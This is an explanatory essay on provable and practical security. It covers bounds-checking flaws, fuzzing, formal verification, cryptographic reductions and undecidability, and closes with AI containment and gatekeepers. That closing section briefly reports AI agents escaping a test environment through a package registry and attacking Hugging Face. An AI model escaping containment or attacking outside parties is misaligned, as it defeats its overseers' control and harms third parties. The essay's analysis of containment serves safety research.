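# Provable Security and Practical Security: Showing a Complex System Safe Enough Without a Complete Proof

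## What it means to show that a system is safe

Provable security and practical security are two standards for deciding whether a computer system is safe enough to rely on. Provable security rests on a mathematical argument that the system cannot misbehave in some stated way. Practical security rests on the cost of an attack: the system may well have a weakness, but finding and using it would take more than any likely attacker has. (Cryptographers give "provable security" a narrower meaning, a proof that breaking a scheme is at least about as hard as solving a stated problem. In this section it means security backed by proofs about the system itself.)

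Neither standard amounts to absolute safety, which would mean that no attack of any kind could make the real system do harm. Official guidance does not require absolute safety either. Under one definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a system is adequately secure when it is "as secure as reasonably practicable", meaning that making it more secure would disproportionately harm its other objectives, such as performance.

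### A routine that reads from a buffer

Suppose a program keeps ten bytes in a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with positions 0 to 9. Other data, perhaps somebody's password, lie on either side of it. A routine receives requests made up of two whole numbers, a start position *s* and a length *n*, and sends back *n* bytes beginning at *s*. If *s* = 2 and *n* = 3, it sends the bytes at positions 2, 3 and 4. If the routine doesn't check these numbers, then for *s* = 0 and *n* = 20 it sends the whole buffer and the ten bytes after it.

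A fault of this kind, an out-of-bounds read, caused Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, the software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014) traces it to a missing check on one type of request message. Heartbleed exposed Google, Yahoo, Wikipedia and many others, and a few lines of code fixed it. Out-of-bounds reads remain common and are in the top ten of the 2025 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

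A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must never do. For the routine, it can be that every byte the routine reads, whatever the request, lies at a position from 0 to 9. A flaw is a defect that lets the system violate its specification. One request that makes the routine read outside the buffer is enough to reveal a flaw, but the claim that the routine has no such flaw covers all requests.

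The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do, and what resources the attacker has. Here the attacker might be a stranger on the network who can send any request and read the responses, but who cannot touch the machine. Proofs of secrecy build such assumptions into the specification. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the usual method, in which two states of a system count as equivalent if the attacker cannot tell them apart, and the proof shows that every step of execution keeps equivalent states equivalent. For the buffer routine, the proof would compare two runs that differ only in the password stored in adjacent memory. If the same requests get the same responses in both runs, the responses reveal nothing about the password. If the attacker can also measure response times, the two runs must take the same time as well.

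### What a test establishes

Suppose the programmer adds a check that refuses any request unless *s* + *n* ≤ 10, then tests the routine. The request (2, 3) works, (0, 10) returns the whole buffer, and the routine refuses (0, 20). Strictly, these results show only that the routine handles these three requests correctly on this machine. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from proving programs correct to testing them, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence".

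The one exception is testing every possible input. If *s* and *n* were eight-bit numbers, 65,536 tests would cover every request, and for a routine this simple they would amount to a proof. On a modern machine each number has 64 bits, so there are 2^128 possible requests, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Wheeler calculates that testing a program with inputs of that size would take 1.35 × 10^22 years at 0.8 billion tests a second.

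The new check has a flaw. A 64-bit sum that reaches 2^64 wraps around to zero, like a car's mileage counter. If *s* = 2^64 − 5 and *n* = 10, the true sum is 2^64 + 5, but the machine stores 5 and the request passes. Memory addresses wrap around too, so the read begins five bytes before the buffer, in somebody else's data. About one random request in 1.7 × 10^18 wrongly passes the check this way. A program that sent a billion random requests a second would need about fifty years, on average, to hit one. A programmer who knows about wraparound can spot the mistake in a minute by reading the line.

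Fuzzing tests a program with very many generated inputs to try to make it fail. Good fuzzers start from valid inputs, introduce small errors, and keep the variants that reach new parts of the code. Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, used this method on the last version of OpenSSL that contained the Heartbleed bug. Most reads past the end of a buffer do not crash a program, so Böck added a tool that reports any access outside a buffer's bounds. The fuzzer took about six hours to find the bug, which had been in released versions for two years.

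Böck knew there was a bug to find, although he tried not to use any specific knowledge of it. The fuzzer he used was also barely known and harder to use when Heartbleed was discovered. He ran the same set-up on the newest OpenSSL code and found nothing. That result is welcome, but the code may have no flaws, or its flaws may need a different kind of search.

### What a proof establishes

A better check accepts a request only if *n* ≤ 10 and *s* ≤ 10 − *n*. A short argument shows that it works:

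1. If a request fails the check, the routine reads nothing.
2. If *n* = 0, the routine again reads nothing.
3. Otherwise *n* lies between 1 and 10, so 10 − *n* lies between 0 and 9 and the subtraction cannot wrap around. The last position that the routine reads is *s* + *n* − 1, which is at most (10 − *n*) + *n* − 1 = 9. The first is *s*, which is at least 0.

Those cases cover all 2^128 requests, so no input makes the routine read outside the buffer, *given the model*. That qualification matters because the flawed check also has a proof if we treat *s* and *n* as unbounded whole numbers: when *s* + *n* ≤ 10, the last position is at most 9. The reasoning is correct for an idealised machine whose numbers never wrap around, but numbers on the real machine do.

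Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification for every input. Proofs about real programs run to many thousands of lines, so people use a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. Lean (2026), a programming language and proof assistant, does this checking in a small kernel. Other programmers have written independent kernels in other languages, so users don't have to rely on a single kernel to check a proof.

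The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the real system: the specification, the model of the environment, the hardware and the proof checker. The seL4 project, which develops a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system), has listed its trusted base unusually carefully. *What the Proof Implies* states that buffer-overflow attacks cannot succeed on verified configurations if the proof's assumptions are true. A separate page, *What the Proofs Assume*, lists those assumptions, including that the hardware works to specification, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound initial state. The secrecy proof does not cover an attacker who measures timing. The page concludes that even with a mathematical proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

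Failures in the trusted base do occur. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, revealed two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One allowed denial-of-service attacks, which nobody had written a specification to rule out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that the proofs assume is correct. The proof checker could not have caught either bug. As Donaldson points out, a checker rejects bad proofs but cannot detect a mistake in the statement being proved.

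Proof checkers can also be wrong, though more rarely. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a very short, bogus proof of the theorem appear to have been checked.

### Shannon's two kinds of secrecy

Cryptographers had to face the gap between what is possible and what is practical earlier than software engineers did. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote a classified report whose abstract (Shannon (1945)) separates the question of whether a cipher "can be solved" given unlimited time from the problem of making a solvable cipher difficult to solve. Diffie (2015) identifies that report as the root of Shannon's later public papers, including *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which set out the distinction in full.

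Theoretical secrecy concerns an attacker with unlimited time and manpower. Its strongest form is perfect secrecy. Write *M* for a message and *E* for the encrypted text that the attacker intercepts. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every *M* and *E*,

P(*M* | *E*) = P(*M*),

so that the probability of each message is the same after the interception as before it. The smallest example has two messages and two equally likely keys. Under key A, "yes" becomes 0 and "no" becomes 1; under key B it is the other way round. An attacker who intercepts a 0 knows that the message was "yes" if the key was A and "no" if it was B, and is no wiser.

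The one-time pad does the same for long messages by using a fresh random key symbol for every symbol of text. An attacker who tries every key gets every possible message of that length and cannot tell which one is real, so no amount of computing power helps. The drawback is that the pad must be as long as everything its users want to send, and they must never reuse any part of it, because Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

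Most ciphers offer practical secrecy. If the key is short, an attacker who has intercepted enough text can in principle find the one key that decrypts it into meaningful text. For a cipher that replaces each letter of English with another, Shannon estimated that the solution is nearly always unique after around 50 letters. Beyond that point, only the work needed to find the key protects the message. Shannon measured this work with the work characteristic *W*(*N*), the average work, for example in hours of human effort, needed to find the key from *N* letters of intercepted text. *W*(*N*) falls as *N* grows and then levels off. A good practical cipher keeps *W*(*N*) high for as many letters as its users will send under one key, or at least high enough that the message no longer needs to be secret by the time an attacker reads it.

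The number of keys sets only an upper limit on the work needed to break a cipher. The letter-replacement cipher has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, and a machine that tried one every microsecond would need trillions of years to try them all. Yet people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper, because counting how often each letter occurs eliminates all but a tiny fraction of the keys at once. The designer's task, in Shannon's words, is to "maximize the minimum amount of work the enemy must do", where the minimum covers every method of attack, including unpublished ones.

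The same caution applies to a modern 128-bit key. It has 2^128 possible values, as many as there are requests to the buffer routine. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10^19 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. That rules out guessing, but a cleverer method might need far less work, and confidence that none exists requires other evidence. One way to gain that confidence, which Shannon suggested, is to tie the cipher to a problem already known to be laborious, an idea close to the reductions of modern cryptography.

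### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call a system "secure" may be making any of these claims:

1. **The system is absolutely safe.** No faulty memory chip, compiler bug or bribed operator will ever let the password next to the buffer out.
2. **The system is proved safe relative to a model.** For every request that the model allows, the routine reads only positions 0 to 9.
3. **The system cannot be broken with the effort available.** A flaw may exist, but finding and using it costs more than the attackers in the threat model can spend. Treating this as secure enough is the effort standard.

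A proof relative to a model does not deliver absolute safety, because the trusted base may contain a mistake. It does not guarantee practical security either. A fuzzer could reach the runtime bug even though the zlib proofs remained valid. The one-time pad has the strongest proof in cryptography, but a thief can defeat it by photographing the pad. A system can also be impractical to break even if little has been proved about it. A stranger who could only send random requests would need decades to break the routine with the wraparound flaw, while one who could read its source code would need about a minute. A claim of practical security therefore always needs to specify the attacker and the attacker's resources, just as a proof needs to specify its model.

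Nobody can prove a complex system absolutely safe in the physical world, so we need to know whether the effort standard is good enough to rely on instead. That depends on whether anyone can measure the effort needed to find a flaw that nobody has found yet, and on how much formal verification adds to that effort. Both questions need reassessing once AI can search for flaws with more skilled labour than any human organisation could hire. They are even harder to answer when the system is itself an AI, because nobody knows how to write a specification for it as short and clear as "positions 0 to 9".

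## What "provable security" proves in cryptography

In cryptography, provable security relates the difficulty of breaking a scheme to the difficulty of solving a stated problem, without proving that the problem is hard. This replaces doubt about a complicated scheme with doubt about a simpler problem, which mathematicians may have studied for decades. Shannon outlined the idea, and cryptographers have developed it into a method since the early 1980s.

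### A reduction, step by step

A stream cipher avoids the one-time pad's long random key by using a generator, a public procedure that stretches a short random key into a long pad. The cipher no longer has perfect secrecy, but a weaker guarantee is still possible if we define what counts as a break.

Bad definitions are easy to write. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, gives the example of requiring only that nobody can recover the secret key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets that requirement. Cryptographers therefore define a break through a game between an attacker and a referee:

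1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, say "sell" and "hold".
2. The referee picks a random key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and hands over the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The attacker's advantage is the amount by which their probability of winning exceeds one half. A cipher that keeps this advantage tiny hides even partial information about the message, such as its first letter.

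Now suppose that somebody has a program, *A*, that wins 60% of these games. *A* can serve as a part in a different machine, one that tells the generator's output from truly random bits. The machine receives a long string, which comes either from the generator or from fair coin tosses, and does the following:

1. It runs *A* and takes the two messages that *A* chooses.
2. It tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it with the string as the pad, and gives *A* the result.
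3. If *A* guesses correctly, the machine answers "generated". Otherwise it answers "random".

If the string is truly random, the encryption is a one-time pad, and *A* is right exactly half the time, whatever its method. If the string came from the generator, *A* is playing the game it wins 60% of the time. The machine therefore answers "generated" for 60% of generated strings and 50% of random ones, a difference that a few hundred trials would reveal.

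This conversion, called a reduction, uses *A* as a subroutine and does not depend on how *A* works, so it applies equally to attacks that nobody has invented yet. It follows that if no feasible test can tell the generator's output from random bits, no feasible attacker can win the game by a noticeable margin.

### Concrete security, and what a reduction loses

Concrete security replaces "feasible" and "noticeable" with numbers. A scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if every attacker running for time at most *t* wins with probability at most ε or, in a guessing game, has an advantage of at most ε. The stream-cipher reduction is what cryptographers call tight, because it preserves both numbers almost perfectly. The machine takes little longer than *A* and has the same ten-point advantage.

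Many reductions are much looser. Suppose a service gives a separate key to each of 2^40 connections, about a trillion, and an attacker succeeds by recovering any one key. To turn this attacker into a solver for one hard instance, the reduction must plant that instance at a random connection and generate all the other keys. The attacker targets the planted connection only once in 2^40 tries on average, so an attacker who succeeds with probability ε yields a solver that succeeds with probability ε/2^40.

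Assume that the problem has 128-bit hardness, meaning that a solver running for *t* steps succeeds with probability at most *t*/2^128. Ignoring the reduction's own running time,

ε/2^40 ≤ *t*/2^128, and therefore ε ≤ *t*/2^88.

The proof starts from a 128-bit assumption but guarantees only 88 bits of security. A million machines, each doing a trillion steps a second, would need about ten trillion years for 2^128 steps but only ten years for 2^88.

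In this example the loss corresponds to a real attack. If every connection starts with the same known text, an attacker can compare each guessed key with all 2^40 ciphertexts at once, and can expect a match after about 2^88 guesses. Other losses may come only from the proof. The original proof for Full Domain Hash, a way of signing messages with RSA, lost a factor that grew with the number of hash values an attacker could compute. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron found a proof whose loss grew only with the number of signatures the attacker could obtain, which is usually far smaller. This improved the guarantee without changing the scheme, and no known attack exploits either loss. A cautious designer can compensate for a loss by choosing longer keys, which make the scheme slower.

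The theorem therefore makes a claim about how much work an attack takes. In the example with 2^40 connections, an attacker who wants a one-in-a-thousand chance of success must perform at least about 2^78 steps, provided that the problem is as hard as assumed and the attacker stays within the rules of the game. Shannon's work characteristic also measures this kind of effort. The reduction adds a lower limit that holds for every method of attack, published or not. A designer can't get such a limit by listing known attacks and estimating the work each one takes.

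Many papers prove a vaguer result, that no attacker succeeds in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Such a theorem doesn't establish security at any particular key length. Goldreich, a leading theorist of the field, calls the convention convenient but inessential, and considers it a mistake to equate the theory with it. Explicit resource bounds are more cumbersome, but they show how much security is lost in a reduction.

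### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

The best-known critics of provable security are Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics "is of limited relevance here" and often produces confusing and misleading papers. The journal version (2007) softened the first claim slightly, to "often of limited relevance". The sequel, *Another Look at "Provable Security". II* (2006), is about how hard it is to interpret a reduction correctly.

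Looking back over the series in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) object partly to the word "proof", because it suggests complete certainty and a technical text that outsiders needn't try to read. Both impressions discourage further scrutiny, so they prefer the word "argument". They accept that proofs force designers to be precise, and that ruling out some categories of attack lets testers concentrate on the rest, though they note that it helps attackers in the same way. But a guarantee can fail because the description of the protocol is incomplete, the definition of the attacker is too weak, the assumption is false, the proof contains an error, or the reduction is so loose that the bound means nothing at practical key lengths.

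Their account of Bluetooth shows how this happens. When two devices pair, they exchange points on an elliptic curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate, and derive a shared key from them. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke it. An intruder between the devices replaces both *y* coordinates with zero. The six-digit numbers still match, because real Bluetooth devices compute them from the *x* coordinates only. A quarter of the time, both devices end up with a key of zero, which the intruder knows. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single abstract object and computed the six digits from the whole point, so in his version the owner would almost certainly have seen two different numbers.

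In a scathing reply to the original paper, Goldreich mainly argues that the only assumptions a designer can justify about an attacker concern computing power, not strategy. An engineer can often rely on intuition about normal conditions, but an attacker deliberately creates abnormal ones after the designer has finished. Goldreich also rejects the suggestion that, since every proof rests on an assumption, one may as well assume that the whole scheme is secure. He argues that people can judge a simple assumption, such as the existence of processes that are easy to run and hard to reverse, but have no reliable intuition about complicated schemes. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, a way of convincing somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Someone relying on untrained intuition would think this impossible for any hard problem, yet it follows from that simple assumption.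 He regards errors in published proofs as a reason for more care, and adds that schemes designed by intuition have failed far more often.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Goldreich, like Koblitz and Menezes, thinks "provable security" is a bad name. He would abolish the random oracle model, a popular idealisation that treats a hash function as a source of perfectly random answers, while Koblitz and Menezes are more comfortable with it. Their main disagreement is about whether a proof for one scheme gives any confidence in a close variant of it. Goldreich thinks it doesn't, unless somebody proves that the difference is harmless.

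The Bluetooth case supports both sides. Koblitz and Menezes were right that a "rigorous proof" can accompany an insecure product. But the theorem was about a slightly different protocol, and the attack exploited the difference. Applying the theorem to the actual product is the kind of step Goldreich warned against. The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi also succeeded without contradicting the proofs about the protocol it targeted. Goldreich has the better case about how to do research, but Koblitz and Menezes have the better case about what a buyer should infer from the label "provably secure".

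### Two proofs with mistakes in them

Optimal asymmetric encryption padding, or OAEP, mixes a message with random data before a public-key function such as RSA encrypts it. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994 with a proof of security, and it became part of widely used standards. Cryptographers believed that the proof covered an attacker who, even after seeing the target ciphertext, can request decryptions of any other ciphertext. Victor Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that the proof covered only requests made before the attacker sees the target.

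Shoup also showed that no reduction can prove OAEP secure if it treats the encryption function as a black box and assumes only that the function is hard to invert. He described a hypothetical function that is hard to invert but lets an attacker change the hidden input in a controlled way. The attacker can alter the target ciphertext so that it decrypts to the same message with a few known bits flipped, ask for the decryption, and flip the bits back. RSA has extra structure that makes a proof possible, and Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern published a valid one for OAEP with RSA in the same year, though with a looser reduction.

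OCB2 fared worse. It is a mode of operation, a way of applying a block cipher to long messages so that outsiders can neither read them nor alter them undetected. Rogaway published it with a proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. The flaw went unnoticed until 2018, when Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitably chosen message can forge another, with certainty and almost no computation. Other researchers soon extended the attack to reading messages. The fault was in how OCB2 used the block cipher, not in the cipher itself. Rogaway's proof relied on a general theorem about two ways of calling the cipher, which holds only if the two never share the same secret mask. OCB2's treatment of the last block of a message broke that condition.

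Bellare and Rogaway were among the founders of concrete security, so inexperience doesn't explain either mistake. Barthe gives subtle flaws like these as one reason to use proof assistants. In 2011, he and three colleagues published a machine-checked proof of OAEP that also corrected small slips in earlier published proofs. A proof checker would probably have caught the flaw in OCB2's proof as well, but it would have accepted Lindell's version of Bluetooth.

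Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptographic software library Crypto++, expects similar trouble for proofs of AI safety. He said so in the online discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), which proposes relying on AI systems and infrastructure with proven safety properties. Dai fears that somebody will offer a proof that a design is safe, and then the proof, or the formal definition of "safe" it uses, will turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers still make both mistakes after decades of practice, on problems that look much easier, and he doubts that AI developers will have decades to learn. Omohundro replied that hostile AI systems will exploit any rules that nobody has proved robust, so the work has to start, beginning with basic infrastructure. That is a good reason to attempt the proofs, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry about relying on them. Machine checking now removes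 much of the risk of a wrong proof, but the risk of a wrong definition remains. The definitions of security for encryption fit on a page, and they still took years to get right.

### Hardness assumptions are beliefs

A reduction can be valid and still rest on a false assumption. Dai (2012), in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, quotes the computer scientist Nick Szabo's argument that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), no machine, however intelligent, can crack ciphers based on them. The argument depends on that condition, and cryptographers believe that their problems are hard mainly because attempts to solve them have failed. The blog Financial Cryptography (2004) quotes with approval one textbook's "Fundamental Tenet of Cryptography", which says that when many smart people have failed to solve a problem, it probably won't be solved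 soon.

In October 2026 two beliefs of this kind turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network with *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had sped these methods up only by factors smaller than any fixed power of *n*. Researchers therefore hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used reductions to show that many other problems were hard if these two were.

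*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude found the algorithm while working, without human input, on cryptographic constructions based on a related problem. The main results are proved in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, so their failures had been part of the evidence that the problems were hard.

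The practical effect is close to nil. Going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 divides the number of steps by *n*^0.0008. For a billion numbers that saves 1.6%, and to halve the work *n* would have to be around 10^376. These figures overstate the gain because they leave out the constant factors in the new method's running time, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". If an attacker could break a cipher only by solving 3SUM on 2^64 numbers, the old method would need 2^128 steps and the new one about 2^127.95, ignoring the constants, a loss of a twentieth of a bit of security. The hypothesis was false because it ruled out any reduction in the exponent, but a user of the cipher cares about the number of steps at one particular size.

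The improvement is so small partly because the reductions are loose. The algorithm gets its speed from computing only selected entries of a large matrix product, and known reductions carry the saving over to 3SUM and shortest paths. Each step loses some of the saving, and the last one keeps half of it for 3SUM and a third for shortest paths. Researchers devised these reductions to prove hardness, for which any surviving improvement in the exponent was enough. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect better exponents.

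A small first improvement can also lead researchers to refute related assumptions. By mid-November Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had a different 3SUM algorithm, which *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* explains in about five pages. With the same approach, they refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open. Some surprises do have serious consequences for users, such as the July 2026 attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature standard.

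The old reductions are still valid, but, as *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) points out, they are no longer evidence that anything is hard. The note restores the lower bounds for many geometric problems, with almost unchanged proofs, by starting from a different hypothesis, which is also unproven.

A cryptographer choosing an assumption can look for warning signs as well as count failed attempts to refute it. One warning sign is that the problem becomes easier in more generous models of computation. Alman and Vassilevska Williams observe that this had long been known about 3SUM. Given a suitable certificate, for instance, a computer can confirm even the answer "no three numbers add up to zero" in about *n*^1.5 steps. Researchers have found no comparable shortcut for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula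 true, and the hypothesis that it is hard was not refuted in the autumn.

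## Whether undecidability rules out a proof of safety

Hardness assumptions can turn out to be false, but computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer, contains limits that mathematicians have proved. People sometimes cite these limits to argue that nobody can ever show a program to be safe:

1. Safety is a non-trivial property of what a program does, meaning that some programs have it and others don't.
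2. By a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no procedure decides such a property correctly for every program.
3. Therefore nobody can show that any particular system is safe.

The premises are true, apart from a technicality, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

### From every program to one program

Rice's theorem builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. The same limit applies to checking safety. Suppose a perfect checker existed for the rule that a program must read only positions 0 to 9 of a buffer. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that first simulates *P* and then reads position 10. The new program breaks the rule if and only if *P* stops, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

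Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that Rice's theorem covers the function a program computes (which outputs it gives for which inputs), whereas an illegal read is an event during a run. They therefore argue directly from the halting problem, as in the example above. Their argument requires only that at least one program breaks the rule, and that simulating another program first neither breaks the rule nor prevents the program from breaking it afterwards.

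The argument goes wrong when it moves from all programs to one. Premise 2 is that no single procedure works for every program, but the conclusion is that nobody can find a proof for the program in question. The corrected buffer routine has a three-step proof, which the halting problem doesn't affect. Undecidability doesn't even apply to a single program. The routine is either safe or not, so one of two trivial procedures, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no", gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which one does, and a proof can settle that.

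Programmers also choose what to write. Somebody who wants a proof can avoid simulating arbitrary programs before touching the buffer.

### Whether an access right can leak

Computer security researchers dealt with the same issue in the 1970s. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a user about to give somebody a right, such as permission to read a file, can tell who might end up with it.

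They modelled permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (for example, a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One command might let a file's owner share it, so if Sam owns the file Data, he can enter "read" into Joe's cell for Data.

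The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it. Owners can always give their rights away, so the analyst first removes trusted users from the table and then asks what the others could do.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm answers this question for every system and every starting table. They did so by making an access matrix imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of states. The translation works like this:

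| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| Cell *i* of the tape | Subject *sᵢ* |
| Cell *i* + 1 comes after cell *i* | *sᵢ* has the right "own" over *sᵢ₊₁* |
| Cell *i* contains the symbol *X* | *sᵢ* has the right *X* over itself |
| The machine is at cell *i* in state *q* | *sᵢ* has the right *q* over itself |
| Cell *k* is the last one used so far | *sₖ* has the right "end" over itself |

The machine's rules become commands. For example, the rule "when in state *q* and reading *X*, write *Y*, move one cell left and enter state *p*" becomes a command on two subjects, *s* and *s′*. The command checks that *s* owns *s′* and that *s′* has the rights *q* and *X* over itself. If so, it deletes those two rights, gives *s′* the right *Y* over itself, and gives *s* the right *p* over itself. Moves to the right work the same way, with an extra command that creates a new subject when the machine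 goes beyond the last cell used.

At most one command can apply at any moment, so the table goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every machine, so none can answer the safety question for every table.

Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is undecidable even for one fixed set of commands. These commands imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, so no algorithm can classify every starting table as safe or unsafe. If commands cannot create new subjects or objects, the problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the table.

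They nevertheless wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to consider restricted classes of systems or individual ones and had surely realised this already. They found one decidable class, in which each command performs a single operation, but conceded that it was unrealistic. Even the simple file permissions of UNIX fell outside it, because creating a file takes one operation to make the file and another to record its owner.

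In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, though its main theorem stands. One error, which several textbooks had copied, was in the analysis of single-operation systems. The other was in a claimed link between two versions of the safety question. Tripunitara and Li corrected the analysis and proved that the other version is undecidable too.

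### Take-grant systems

A useful restricted class already existed. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system with a fast safety test in the same year, 1976, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security*. The system became the take-grant model, which *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes as a response to the undecidability result.

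The model has a fixed set of commands instead of letting designers invent their own. Each subject or object is a dot in a graph, and an arrow runs from one dot to another when the first has rights over the second. If Ann has the "take" right over Bob, she can acquire any right he has. If she has the "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any right she has. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, giving themselves any rights over them, and can remove rights.

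Rights can even travel against the direction of an arrow if both parties cooperate. Suppose Ann has the take right over Bob and the read right over a file, while Bob has no rights over Ann. Bob can still get access to the file:

1. Bob creates a new object, a box, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Ann takes the grant right over the box from Bob.
3. Ann grants the box the read right over the file.
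4. Bob takes the read right from the box.

The direction of the arrows between subjects therefore doesn't matter. In a graph made up only of subjects, one of them can obtain a right if and only if a chain of take or grant arrows connects it to a subject that already has that right. Files and other passive objects complicate the condition because they cannot start a transfer. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives the exact condition for the general case, which a computer can test in time proportional to the size of the graph.

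The test works even though subjects can create any number of new objects, because no rule can join two parts of the graph that aren't already connected by a chain of take or grant arrows. Ann can acquire a take or grant right only over something already connected to her, and a new object starts with a single arrow, from its creator. A right over an existing file therefore never leaves the connected parts of the graph that contained its original holders. Checking the four rules is enough to prove this for infinitely many possible sequences of commands.

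A small change in a system's rules can determine whether its safety is decidable. Bishop reports a result of Harrison and Ruzzo about access matrices in which nobody can delete or destroy anything. Safety is decidable if each command checks for only one right, but undecidable if commands may check for two.

Take-grant also proved useful in practice. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone describe the seL4 kernel's variant in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*. It has no take rule, and a program can create objects only if it holds authority over unused memory. They produced a machine-checked proof that safety is decidable in an abstract model of the kernel, and showed that the kernel's mechanisms can isolate groups of programs from one another. That proof did not cover the kernel's code, but *seL4 Enforces Integrity* later presented an access-control proof that holds for the C implementation.

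### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applied computability theory to AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply explains that Alfonseca and colleagues knew that a particular program can be proved safe, so they added the premise that a superintelligence would be general enough to run any program as a subroutine. Proving it safe would then mean proving every program safe.

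CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, yet we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing the programs they do. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

The suggestion about subroutines looks weak now that AI agents routinely write and run new code. A better answer to Alfonseca and colleagues is that a system can run arbitrary programs and still provably obey a rule. For example, an interpreter can execute any program it receives but block every instruction to read outside positions 0 to 9. No program can make it break the buffer rule, and nobody has to predict what the programs will do. The interpreter is a gatekeeper, a simple, checkable component that controls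 which actions of a complex, unverified system may take effect.

Kang and Kim accept that such a component can help, but note that it replaces a claim about the program with the claim that every way out passes through the gatekeeper. That claim was false for an OpenAI test environment in July 2026, when AI agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

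The undecidability result matters more when harm is defined broadly. An interpreter can detect an instruction to read position 10, but it can't detect whether a page of text will eventually lead somebody to hurt others. A gatekeeper that judges programs before they run cannot accept all the harmless ones and reject all the harmful ones, so to be safe it has to reject some harmless programs. This is a real drawback, but it doesn't make containment impossible.

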